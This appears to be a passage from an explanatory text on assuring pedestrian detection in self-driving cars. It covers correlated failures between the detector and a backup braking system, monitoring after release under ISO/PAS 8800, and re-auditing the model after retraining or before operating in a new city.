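A separate system that brakes for any obstacle can be an important part of the car's safety case, but it doesn't show that the detector works, though a company might argue that it makes the failed item unimportant. In the test with the cyclist, for example, a backup stopped the car even though the planner had not properly taken the cyclist into account.

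The two systems may also fail together. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100 and the backup also misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases. If both mostly miss people behind parked vans, the rate could be as high as one in 100. The company therefore has to test the backup on the people the detector misses, not just measure its average miss rate over all pedestrians.

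Even when the backup works, the car may brake later and harder than it would have if the detector had found the person in time. Engineers may also change the backup later, or another model of car may use the same detector without it. Each time the backup makes up for a missed detection, the release record should therefore count a success for the backup and a miss for the detector, so that the company knows how often the car depends on the backup.

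### What to monitor after release

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the period after release. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes its guidance on monitoring AI performance over the system's whole life. The draft has sections on collecting data from the road, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and reapproving retrained models.

Crashes are too rare to be the main warning sign, so the company should also record every intervention by the backup and every person whom radar or lidar detected but the camera-based detector missed. It can sort these cases by the groups in the release record, such as people away from crossings whose legs are hidden. Sensor disagreements won't reveal people whom every sensor missed, so someone should also label a random sample of recordings by hand.

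Correct detections made for the wrong reason don't set off any of these alarms, so the company should repeat the audit of correct detections at regular intervals, using new images. It should also watch for changes in the surroundings that could make a shortcut fail, such as a city repainting its crossings or adding cycle lanes. A change in how often pedestrians appear on crossings in the recordings is another reason to repeat the audit, even if recall hasn't fallen.

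A model needs a new audit after any retraining. A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs validation, verification and assessment again. A new camera, different image processing or a changed confidence threshold can also change the detections without retraining. In those cases, the company should rerun the tests in the release record and explain a new sample of detections.

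For a new city, the company should first check how each cue on the list of permitted evidence differs there. Crossings may have different markings, kerbs may be lower or missing, and other kinds of vehicles may hide people's legs. The company should then film local streets and repeat the tests for every group before the cars operate without a safety driver. If a cue looks different or occurs with pedestrians more or less often than before, the company should repeat the full audit, including the checks on the explanations.
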